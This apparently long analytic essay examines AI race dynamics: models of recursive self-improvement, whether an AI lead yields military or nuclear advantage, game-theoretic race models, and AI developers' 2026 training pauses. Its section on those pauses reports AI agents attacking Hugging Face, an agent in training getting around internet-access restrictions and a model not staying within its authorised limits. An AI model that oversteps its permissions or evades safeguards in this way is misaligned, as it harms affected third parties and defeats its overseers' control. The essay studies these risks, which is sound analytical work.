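Researchers can now begin to measure the quantity that Bostrom and Yampolskiy disagreed about. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model a loop in which better AI does more research, the research finds more efficient ways to train AI, and more efficient training produces better AI. They ask when this loop could accelerate progress without more chips or people. Progress could fizzle out even if AI did all the research, because the difficulty of finding further improvements might grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

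The loop accelerates progress if

(return to research) × (research effort gained from better AI) × (capability gained from more efficient training) > 1.

Each factor is an elasticity, meaning the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because training efficiency and the resources going into research have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the last factor from the Epoch Capabilities Index, where one extra point takes about 15% more training efficiency. With a return of 1, each point must therefore raise research effort by at least 15% to produce the next.

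There is little evidence on how much each point adds. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. More recently, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points comes to about 9% a point, compounded. Reaching the 15% threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain.

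Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR note (2026), two of the researchers who worked on the model call these estimates very loose and a first draft. In a survey, technical workers thought AI had made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive. If the true gain was twofold, each point added only about 4%.

A different assumption about how fast training efficiency improves could reverse the conclusion. Estimates range from about threefold to tenfold a year. At tenfold, with nothing else changed, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, so a gain of 9% would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. The calculation therefore cannot rule out that such an acceleration has begun, but it suggests a slower loop is more likely, mainly because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

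The threshold also affects whether the lag shrinks or grows. If two countries have equal numbers of chips and researchers and neither copies the other, the follower gains ground below the threshold, because the country with the better AI improves by a smaller percentage each year. Above the threshold, the leader improves faster and pulls away. A country with seven times as many chips could stay ahead even below the threshold, but its lead would tend to settle at a level that reflected its extra chips instead of growing without limit.

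Several signs suggest that the loop is getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. In July OpenAI said that the share of its research computing power used for running coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart showing that the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. The two OpenAI figures measure how much AI its researchers use, and their progress could have sped up by much less.

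Tests of AI working alone have been less impressive. According to The Decoder, METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants' 82 improvements had together made training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that each further 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work and cost about $2,500, though it stressed that the figure was very uncertain. It then gave six AI models a highly optimised version to improve, with a budget of up to $10,000. AI agents had made only small contributions so far.

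Starting from such an optimised version makes the test hard because people had already found many of the easy improvements. But a leading laboratory would face the same difficulty with its own methods. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. Many observers think such agents contribute to research but pick only the low-hanging fruit, meaning the easy improvements. If so, a new model would bring a burst of improvements, and progress would then slow until someone built a more capable model.

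The need to run experiments may be another obstacle. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. A million AI researchers would be much less useful if they had to wait for the same chips. Estimates of how well extra labour can substitute for experiments are inconclusive. Good training data could also run short, and local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

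Forecasts reflect this uncertainty. In August 2025 a panel of experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth of effective computing power, which combines chips with training efficiency, would triple in speed by 2029. A panel of forecasters with strong records gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts are closer than they look, because an AI could build its successor without tripling the speed of progress. Clark also had nine more months of progress to consider, and he has a stake in a company that would benefit if investors agreed with him.

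METR's note says that none of the possible bottlenecks has overwhelming evidence behind it, so "an extended and rapid acceleration" cannot be ruled out. That seems right. The evidence from 2026 favours a lead that grows slowly or not at all, but it comes from a period when people still did much of the work.

### From better AI to a stronger army

A state with much better AI would still have to turn it into military power. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Weisiger, 2025) argues that superior intelligence wins fewer wars than people expect. A competent enemy avoids being predictable, so even a perfect strategist sometimes loses. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 looks brilliant in hindsight, but its army could have been cut off in the Ardennes if the French and British had understood the plan sooner. An AI might have found the best plan available, but that plan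 would still have been risky.

New weapons also take time to make. James Fearon, in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), points out that a state with a brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories to build it and an army that has learned to use it. People with conflicting interests have to make thousands of decisions in the process. Weisiger adds that the enemy will destroy many of the new weapons and adapt to the rest, as both sides in Ukraine have adapted to drones by using jamming and nets. How quickly a state can replace its losses then limits what its AI can achieve.

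Those who expect dominance reply that AI would speed up production too, by designing robots that build more robots. This could eventually give the leader an enormous advantage. But existing factories would have to build the first robots, and pimpale notes that China has greater industrial capacity than the United States. So the state with the best AI might not be able to produce the most weapons with it. A six-month lead in software could easily disappear while workers were building the first new factory.

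A lead of a few months could matter most in cyberwarfare, because it does not need factories. Weisiger thinks this is the most plausible area for AI to outperform people by a wide margin. He doubts it would leave an enemy defenceless, because Russia had every reason to use its best cyberweapons against Ukraine and they did not disable the country. Fearon is more worried, and allows that a state might gain a large battlefield advantage, at least for a while, if it could remove every flaw from its own systems while shutting down the enemy's communications. Russia did not have those capabilities, so its failure is limited evidence about a state that did.

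Military AI could also decide wars over disputed territory without giving anyone control of the world. Fearon mentions that better targeting might help China disable American forces near Taiwan at the start of an attack. But he guesses that AI will favour defenders once both sides have it, because attacking troops have to cross open ground under better-aimed fire.

### Could AI overcome nuclear deterrence?

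Winning on the battlefield is not enough to dominate a nuclear power. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, it could not have resisted a determined great power without a strong ally. Now it can threaten to destroy cities without first defeating anyone's army, so even a state with far more soldiers, tanks or wealth cannot safely invade it.

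Nuclear deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace describe three ways to undermine this capability in a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez. A state could destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons at once, cut the links between the rival's leaders and their weapons, or shoot down whatever the rival launched.

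Missile submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, the oceans are vast and noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors and directing fleets of underwater drones. But the defender could jam the sensors or create false targets by playing recordings of a submarine underwater. A submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed one submarine would gain very little.

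Missile launchers on trucks are more exposed. Winter-Levy thinks AI is well suited to finding them, because the United States probably already collects more satellite images than its analysts can study, and China shows off its launchers in parades. AI could greatly reduce the area an attacker had to search, but the defender could respond cheaply by covering roads with nets, building decoys or driving the launchers faster.

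Fearon thinks states can protect their most important systems from cyberattack by disconnecting them from outside networks and using randomly chosen codes on paper. Even if a cyberattack cut the links between leaders and weapons, it would probably disable the weapons only temporarily, so the attacker would also have to destroy them or overthrow the government.

A perfect missile shield would not solve the problem either, because nuclear weapons can arrive in other ways. A threatened state could smuggle small bombs into enemy cities or release them from underwater drones near ports. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because of American missile defences.

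The attacker's greatest difficulty may be knowing whether its plan would work. Fearon stresses that a disarming strike would need thousands of uncertain steps and that nobody could rehearse it against the real target. If a plan needed 1,000 independent steps to succeed, each with a 99.9% chance, the whole plan would have a 37% chance. Aiming several weapons at each target could improve the odds, but not if they all shared an undetected fault, such as an AI that mistook a certain kind of decoy for a submarine. Even a strike that destroyed 95% of a rival's 600 warheads would leave 30.

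Pimpale makes the most detailed case on the other side. Pimpale's scenario is set in the mid-2030s, with AI that makes known technologies much cheaper but is not necessarily superintelligent. The attacker strikes without warning in peacetime, when most nuclear weapons are in silos, ports and bases at known locations. Missiles launched from nearby submarines arrive in under ten minutes, while the defender's leaders need at least 15 minutes to understand what is happening and respond. The attacker then has to find only the few submarines at sea and intercept whatever survives.

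This argument has some historical support. According to pimpale, the United States could track almost all Soviet missile submarines in the 1980s. A secret American study in 1983 also found that, on generous assumptions, a new missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. The vulnerability of submarines and silos may therefore change over time, and submarines that are hard to find today may not stay safe. An attacker can also test parts of its plan in peacetime, for example by secretly following submarines for months.

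But the missile shield in this plan would be enormous. The United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, and pimpale puts their accuracy at 55%. The plan calls for thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in space. An attacker could disguise some of the space interceptors as civilian satellites, but it would be hard to hide the purpose of so many from rival intelligence services.

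Pimpale estimates that a state would need two to five years to prepare such a strike after gaining a sufficient lead in AI, which is much longer than the present lag. If China stayed six months behind the United States, then six months into the preparation it would have the AI that the United States had at the start. It would have at least 18 months left to use that AI to design decoys and new ways to deliver its own weapons. The plan therefore works only if the lead widens first, or if the defender reacts very slowly. Pimpale argues that an attacker with better AI could find ways around new defences faster than the defender could invent them, but concedes that keeping the ability to retaliate tends to be much easier than defending against retaliation.

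Winter-Levy thinks the result depends on how fast AI progress turns into military advantage, compared with how fast threatened states adapt. Rivals would have time to respond if a state filled the oceans with sensors, but they might not notice if it became much better at analysing the satellite images it already had. This hidden progress seems the most likely way for a short lead to endanger nuclear forces, although it would threaten mobile launchers more than submarines.

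The leading state might not need to attack. Pimpale suggests that it could reveal its capabilities and let its rival surrender without a war. But the threat would work only if the rival believed that a strike would succeed, and demonstrating the weapons would help the rival find countermeasures. The rival would also have to believe that the leading state was willing to take the risk. Fearon compares conflicts between nuclear states to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A government fighting for its survival will usually accept more risk than one seeking world domination.

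Given these arguments, a lead of a few months is unlikely to let one nuclear power disarm another with any confidence. The arguments are weaker against a lead that grew for several years, because nobody can list the weapons the leader might invent. Fearon acknowledges this problem, but replies that if we may imagine AI having any power, such as control over people's minds, no policy could protect against it. That is a fair objection to the method, but it does not show how unlikely such inventions are.

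### What would favour each side

Several observations could shift the balance between these views before anyone had to test them in a war.

| What to observe | Would favour a wide or decisive lead | Would favour a narrow or indecisive lead |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort gained per point of AI capability | Stays above about 15% without extra chips | Stays well below 15%, or falls as easy improvements run out |
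| Time that followers need to match the leader's best model | Grows after the leader hands its research to AI | Stays at a few months |
| Models that followers copy or steal | Fall behind again within weeks | Serve as a base for rapid improvement |
| Time from a weapon's design to mass production | Falls to months | Remains years |
| Contest between finding and hiding nuclear weapons | Navies can follow every enemy submarine for long periods | Decoys and quieter submarines keep up with better sensors |

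AI companies could provide much of the evidence about research. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their training methods improve, how they divide spending between people, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The best test would be to give research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress, but this would be expensive. Companies could more cheaply ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

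Evidence about nuclear forces will be harder to get, since a navy that learned to track every enemy submarine would try to hide that ability. Outsiders may have to watch the threatened states instead. If those states kept more submarines at sea, moved their launchers more often or built new delivery systems, it would suggest that they thought their forces were becoming vulnerable, though they might be wrong.

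## Does a close race make developers take more risks?

A lead of a few months may be too short to disarm a nuclear power, but it could still affect how carefully people build AI. A developer with a long lead can use part of it for testing, while one with a rival close behind may fear that every extra week of tests will let the rival win. Several researchers have modelled such races formally. Hostility makes a race more dangerous in all of their models, but closeness does so only in some.

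### A race in which safety costs speed

Most later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as intended, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions.

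Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the next team by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only with a safety level below *s* − *D*. Winning that way is worth almost *s* − *D* to the follower, since that is its chance of avoiding a disaster. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower will therefore overtake if

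*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), or more simply *s* > *D*/*e*.

The leader prevents this by choosing a safety level of *D*/*e*, or complete safety if *D* is at least as large as *e*.

With an enmity of 0.8, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75%. A leader that is 0.6 ahead chooses 0.75, and the chance falls to 25%. If the leader with the smaller lead chose 0.5 instead, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.3. Winning this way would be worth about 0.3 to the follower, compared with 0.1 for letting the leader win.

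These leads are measured in units of the advantage a team would gain by abandoning all its precautions, so the size of a lead depends on how long complete safety would delay the project. If the delay would be two years, a six-month lead counts as 0.25, and the chance of disaster at the same enmity is 69%. If the delay would be only six months, a team with the same lead could take every precaution without falling behind. Nobody knows how long it would take to make human-level AI safe, so nobody can say whether China's present lag of roughly four to nine months makes the race close in this sense.

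The percentages also depend on the model's assumptions, so they are not forecasts. In the model, a team without precautions is certain to cause a disaster, and each unit of safety given up adds the same amount of speed. The finding that a small lead is dangerous depends mainly on assuming that the highest score always wins, because then even a tiny reduction in safety can decide the race.

### What the teams know about each other

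Armstrong and colleagues also ask what happens when teams know less. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. When *µ* is large, skill usually decides the race and cutting corners gains little. If none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of *µ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that number exceeds 1. For an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

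| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Teams are always safest when they don't know where they stand in the race. A team that can see a rival just ahead knows how little safety it would have to give up to win. Without that information, it would be taking a risk for an uncertain gain.

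The case for teams publishing their capabilities is less clear. At an enmity of 0.5 and a *µ* of 0.5, the chance of disaster with two teams is 67% if capabilities are public and 78% if each team knows only its own. Openness can therefore reduce the risk when the teams are less hostile and cutting corners gives a team a large advantage.

More teams usually make disaster more likely, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and they seldom win against many rivals. With an enmity of 0.5 and a *µ* of 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk of disaster from 3% to about 1%.

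Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams merge, share discoveries and agree on common aims. Their model leaves out the danger that a merged project would hold too much power, so it supports merging only as a way to prevent accidents.

### When the follower can still win

Real research involves luck, and the better team sometimes loses. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add this to the model. If two states have scores of *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

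1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))).

The number *m* measures how decisive a small advantage is. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 77% if *m* is 6 and more than 99% if *m* is 30. As *m* grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches *D*/*e*, as in the earlier model.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that races are usually more dangerous when small advantages are decisive. They also find that publishing capabilities can lower risk if states learn that they are far apart and relax, or raise it if they learn that they are close and cut corners. The second effect is stronger only when *m* is high, above about 6 in their main example. Below that, public information is safer than private information. Whether openness between bitter rivals is dangerous therefore depends on how predictable research is. AI research may be fairly predictable when developers are making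 larger versions of existing models, and much less so when they need a new idea.

They also consider a race in which the loser's precautions matter too, because both sides run risky tests. Each state then takes less care, since it bears the full burden of its own precautions but controls only part of the danger. The break-ins of 2026 happened during tests at several companies, which fits this version better than one in which only the winner can cause a disaster.

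*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models when states deploy a technology. Two states gradually learn more about it, partly by chance. In each period, each state can deploy what it has or wait until it understands the technology better. A state that fully masters the technology can deploy it without risk. A state that deploys sooner might win immediately, but might also cause a disaster that harms both states.

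In this model a close race can be safer than an unequal one. If enmity is high and the follower's weaker technology has a good chance of working, the follower takes a risk on it, because waiting would probably mean losing. The danger falls if the follower catches up, because it can then get the same performance from a technology it understands better. If enmity is moderate or the follower's technology is poor, the follower waits, and catching up increases the danger. Stafford and colleagues compare the follower to a runner slightly too far behind to win honestly, who is more tempted to take a short cut than someone level with the leader or hopelessly behind.

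This result depends on the follower being able to win from behind. In the model, deploying early can end the race however much the leader knows. Stafford and colleagues acknowledge that a race would work differently if the follower gave up once the leader was far enough ahead. The result is more likely to apply to AI if a state with a slightly worse system could use it quickly enough to gain a lasting advantage. If the state would need several years to turn a better system into military power, an early gamble would be less tempting.

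Stafford and colleagues also show how making a technology safer can make a disaster more likely. In one example, with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if the risk of disaster from doing so is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20% the follower waits, and above 20% the leader waits too. Reducing the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both states to deploy instead of waiting, which would raise the overall risk. This happens less at high enmity, where states are more willing to deploy anyway, and it stops once the technology is safe enough. The result is a reason to be careful about small safety improvements that make a dangerous system look acceptable.

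### When disaster is worse than defeat

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is never worse than losing to the most hated rival. Some officials may see it that way, but it is a strange assumption when the disaster is human extinction. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) let disaster be much worse than defeat and find that self-interest alone can lead states to accept a moratorium on superintelligence.

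Their two states choose between pausing, which is completely safe, and racing, which gives a 15% chance of disaster if the racing state wins. A safe victory is worth 1 and a disaster costs *C*. Suppose that the states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing, and the outcome depends on capability with only a little luck. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 0.5. A state that races against a pausing rival raises its chance of winning to about 82%, but 15% of those victories are disasters. Its expected payoff is

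0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*).

This is less than 0.5 when *C* is above about 1.6. Beyond that point, neither state gains by breaking a mutual pause.

A state will pause while its rival races only if *C* is much higher, above about 8.9 under the same assumptions, because it would still face most of the danger and would probably lose the race. If *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable. Both states would prefer the pause, but each will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same. If *C* is below 1.6, both race.

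In an unequal race, the leader may also pause while the follower races, which is what critics of a one-sided pause fear. This happens when the lead is slightly more than the follower could gain by racing and *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6. The remedy in the model is to make the prize smaller or disaster look worse, which gives the follower less reason to race.

The result depends on the assumptions that *C* can exceed the value of winning and that a government has only two policies to choose from. A government could also continue at a slower pace, and Roussel and colleagues suggest that this might be best in some conditions. They also treat each state as one rational actor that chooses only once, although an American president thinks about elections and a state could change its policy every month. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work for the Future of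 Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence.

Roussel and colleagues are too optimistic when they argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as a serious cost. Their evidence includes the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries signed in 2023, and President Biden's order on AI safety that year. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Public concern could still push governments towards a pause, but their policies have not moved steadily in that direction.

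### Races against imagined rivals

Teams in these models may not know each other's capabilities, but they never misjudge the odds as badly as governments have. In June 1942 German officials decided against a full-scale atomic bomb project because they expected it to take too long to affect the war. The United States was just starting to spend heavily on its own project, largely because it feared a German bomb. By 1944 the Manhattan Project was using about 0.4% of American national income. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to support the research, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

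In this case, better information would probably have slowed the race, which fits the finding by Emery-Xu and colleagues that states may relax when they learn they are far apart. The case does not refute the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which teams have no false beliefs to correct. But it does limit how far their warning about information applies in practice, because learning that a rival has given up is very different from learning that it is one step behind.

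The models fit the end of the Manhattan Project less well. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the first atomic test, in July 1945, as a case of pressing ahead despite Edward Teller's fear that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. But Germany had surrendered in May, so the United States was no longer racing it to build a bomb. By then the project had other purposes, including defeating Japan, and a momentum of its own. The test is also weak evidence that a race made the physicists neglect safety, because they had checked Teller's calculation in 1942, when fear of Germany was strong.

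In the late 1950s, American officials feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The US Air Force estimated that the Soviets might have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the belief by boasting that his factories were producing missiles "like sausages". In 1961 American intelligence concluded that the Soviets had about four, while the United States had about 40.

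The American build-up continued after the discovery, and the United States had more than 1,000 such missiles by 1965. Factories, budgets and political promises were already in place, so correcting the mistake in 1961 did much less good than avoiding it in 1957 would have done. A country that started a crash programme to build AGI because of a false report about China might also find it hard to stop.

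The missile gap shows that fear of falling behind can speed up a programme, but the submarine K-19 is better evidence of how that fear affects precautions. The Soviet leadership hurried it to sea without a backup cooling system. The Soviet Union was a follower with a usable but inferior technology and a bitter rival, much like the dangerous follower that Stafford and colleagues describe.

An imagined race also contributed to the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, but Soviet officials seem to have assumed that it continued in secret, and they expanded their own. The imagined race was therefore partly responsible for the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk.

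These cases show that a state can take all the risks of a race without a serious competitor, and its beliefs about its rival may matter more than the actual size of its lead. They are not evidence that most races are imaginary, because people are more likely to retell the mistaken ones as warnings. American intelligence also made the opposite error when it expected the first Soviet atomic bomb several years later than it came.

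### The changed pause policy and the pauses of 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes the safeguards the company will use as its models become more dangerous. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

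This policy is close to the behaviour of the leader in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, whose level of safety depends on its lead. It is defensible, because if a careful company stops and a less careful one overtakes it, the world may end up with a more dangerous system than if neither had stopped. But a competitor can adopt the same policy for the same reason. Two companies that will pause only when well ahead will both keep going when they are level, even if each would prefer that both stopped. A promise to pause if the other does would suit that situation better, as long as each could check that the other had kept its word.

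The companies did pause some training a few months later, although they had close rivals. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI suspended some training of its latest models for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra*. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic described pausing some of its riskier training for several weeks.

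OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. It paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Reuters.

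These pauses count against the simplest version of the race argument, in which a close rival forces a developer to keep going. The companies may have paused for several reasons. The incidents gave them new evidence that their systems were dangerous. Much of the harm also fell on the company responsible, which had to deal with customers, investigators and possible lawsuits, whereas in the basic models of a race, a disaster harms everyone equally. A company that expects to suffer from its own accidents has a selfish reason to prevent them, even in a race. Finally, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused in August, so each lost less ground to the other than if it had paused alone.

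The pauses are weaker evidence about what would happen if safety required a much longer delay. Two weeks is a small part of even a four-month lead, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra within a week of restarting its largest training run. The pauses also followed visible failures. Pausing would be a harder decision for a developer that saw no warning signs or would have to stop for a year. Competition may therefore be more likely to shorten pauses, and to make companies require more evidence before pausing, than to prevent pauses altogether.

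The companies also made some attempt to coordinate. In September Amodei called for the industry to agree on the pace of progress and committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that commitment. In Roussel and colleagues' terms, this looks like an effort to build the trust that a mutual pause requires, although letting evaluators in is a much smaller concession than giving up a lead.

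### Three risks at once

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence would expose the United States to three dangers: losing the race, provoking a war, or winning and then losing control of what it had built. Past arms races also carried the risks of defeat and war. The risk that the weapon itself might take power is new, and winning the race would not remove it.

They describe several ways in which racing makes loss of control more likely. It leaves less time to solve alignment and draws money and people away from safety research. It makes American and Chinese researchers less willing to work together, and it encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder. Developers may also disagree in good faith about what is safe, in which case the least cautious one decides for everybody. If ten developers each independently had a 90% chance of correctly judging that a system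 was too dangerous to build, there would still be a 65% chance that at least one went ahead.

Governments might accept such odds. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. The Cold War slogan "better dead than Red" expressed a similar preference. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, someone who believed the slogan would give *C* a value of zero or less, and would race against an equal rival whenever the prize was large.

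Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see less secrecy and fewer controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race, and China does not openly talk or act as if it were trying to get there before the United States. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people linked to the United States have created and promoted almost all of the story about such a race. Many of them work in the technology industry, which has a commercial interest in it. Washington has also been inconsistent, repeatedly relaxing its controls on selling advanced chips to China.

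This reading fits the Chinese government's emphasis on adoption, but Chinese companies may be racing even if the state is not. In autumn 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, announced a plan to develop superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. Also, a state that is short of chips might behave much like one that has decided not to race. Rendall and colleagues describe only China's present public behaviour, and they warn that Beijing could start racing if it became convinced that Washington already was.

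They recommend sharing safety research even with rivals, because no state benefits when another loses control of a superintelligence. The United States did something similar during the Cold War when it gave the Soviet Union information about the coded locks on its nuclear weapons. Stafford and colleagues would caution that a small improvement in safety might persuade a hesitant state to deploy a system it would otherwise have left alone. Both positions can hold, depending on the rivals' intentions. Sharing almost any safety method helps if rivals are already determined to deploy, but if they are still holding back, it is better to share methods that remove most of the danger than ones that remove only a little.

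### The case for racing

The strongest case for racing accepts that AI may be very dangerous. Leopold Aschenbrenner's version is that the United States should compete hard so that it has a lead when the danger is greatest. It could then use some of that lead to devote extra months to alignment, and negotiate international safety rules from a stronger position. He argues that if the United States held back and China caught up, neither country could be careful without risking falling behind. He also fears that superintelligence could make a dictatorship's rule permanent.

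The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports part of this argument, because a leader that is far enough ahead can take full safety precautions and still win. The argument is stronger if the rival would be reckless, since the winner's precautions then matter more than the speed of the race. Anyone who argues that the leader should stop needs to explain why the next developer would do better.

However, racing to build a lead may also make the rival more hostile. For example, a leader with a lead of 0.2 can choose a safety level of 0.5 when the enmity is 0.4. If racing increases its lead to 0.3 but doubles the enmity to 0.8, its safety level falls to about 0.38. Racing also brings the dangerous period closer, which leaves less time for research that does not depend on having the most advanced systems.

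Rendall and colleagues raise further problems with Aschenbrenner's plan. China would have to refrain from attacking before the United States reached superintelligence. The United States would then have to persuade China to accept its safety rules, or else disarm China and overthrow its government without unacceptable losses. American leaders would also have to want to use the lead to make AI safer, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration does. Using the lead this way would mean giving it up, which is hardest when everyone has spent years treating it as the goal.

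The lead that matters in the model is over the next team, wherever that team is, and the two strongest AI developers are both American. A company that is six months ahead of China may be only weeks ahead of a competitor in the same city. It cannot use the national lead to take more time over safety unless the other American developers slow down too. The government could require them all to do so, but the Trump administration and other opponents of AI regulation have cited the danger of losing ground to competitors as a reason against such rules.

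## Does racing for military AI make war more likely?

A state that is losing a race for AI can cut corners on safety, but it can also launch a preventive attack on the leader to stop it from becoming stronger later. Racing could also lead to war through an ordinary dispute, such as one over an island or an ally, if AI that both states had hurried into their command systems pushed them to escalate. The risk of preventive attack depends on what governments believe about future AI, while the risk of escalation depends on how present AI behaves and how officers use it.

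States have attacked weapons programmes before. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but let China test its first bomb in 1964. In 1969, during a border conflict, Soviet diplomats hinted at a strike on China's nuclear sites, but the Soviet Union did not carry one out. A preventive attack on a nuclear power's AI projects would therefore be a new step.

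### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that anyone who accepts the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence should also expect the race to provoke an attack. They derive this from two assumptions made by people who favour racing, and defend neither assumption themselves.

The first assumption is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. This would require a sudden leap in military capability, because rivals could keep pace with gradual improvement or see the result coming and interfere. Superintelligence would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence.

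The second assumption is that governments understand all this, act rationally and care most about their own survival. A government that did not see the importance of superintelligence would have no reason to race for it.

If China's government accepts both assumptions, it must see an American project as a threat to its existence. An all-out nuclear attack would cause the destruction China wants to avoid. But a limited attack on data centres and chip factories, using hackers, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, might seem less risky than waiting. China would have to act before the project finished because, under these assumptions, it could not resist afterwards.

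Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States might avoid an attack by its rivals, and each has a drawback. Its rivals might not have noticed the importance of superintelligence, but then the United States would have nobody to race against. It might keep its progress secret, but rivals would probably detect a project of this size through its electricity use, supply chains and hiring. Or its rivals might expect to win and so have no need to attack, but that would require a very close race, which would leave no time for safety.

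If rivals can steal the research, the United States gains no lasting lead, and if they cannot, they have more reason to attack. In one war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, players who had fallen behind regularly started military conflicts, although players may be more willing to do so than real leaders because their own cities are not at risk.

Katzke and Futerman call the choice between racing and holding back a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if it expects the other to do so. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and its rival gets 0. Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 10*p*, and racing is worth

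2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*.

The state should hold back if *p*, the probability that its rival will hold back, is more than one-ninth. This threshold is low because it comes from assuming that winning the race is worth little more than a draw. If winning were worth 9, the threshold would be 50%.

They also describe a rational government that builds superintelligence despite a 10% chance of losing control of it, because it sees a 20% chance that China will otherwise build it. By their reasoning, the same government would stop if inspections reduced the chance of China building it to below 10%.

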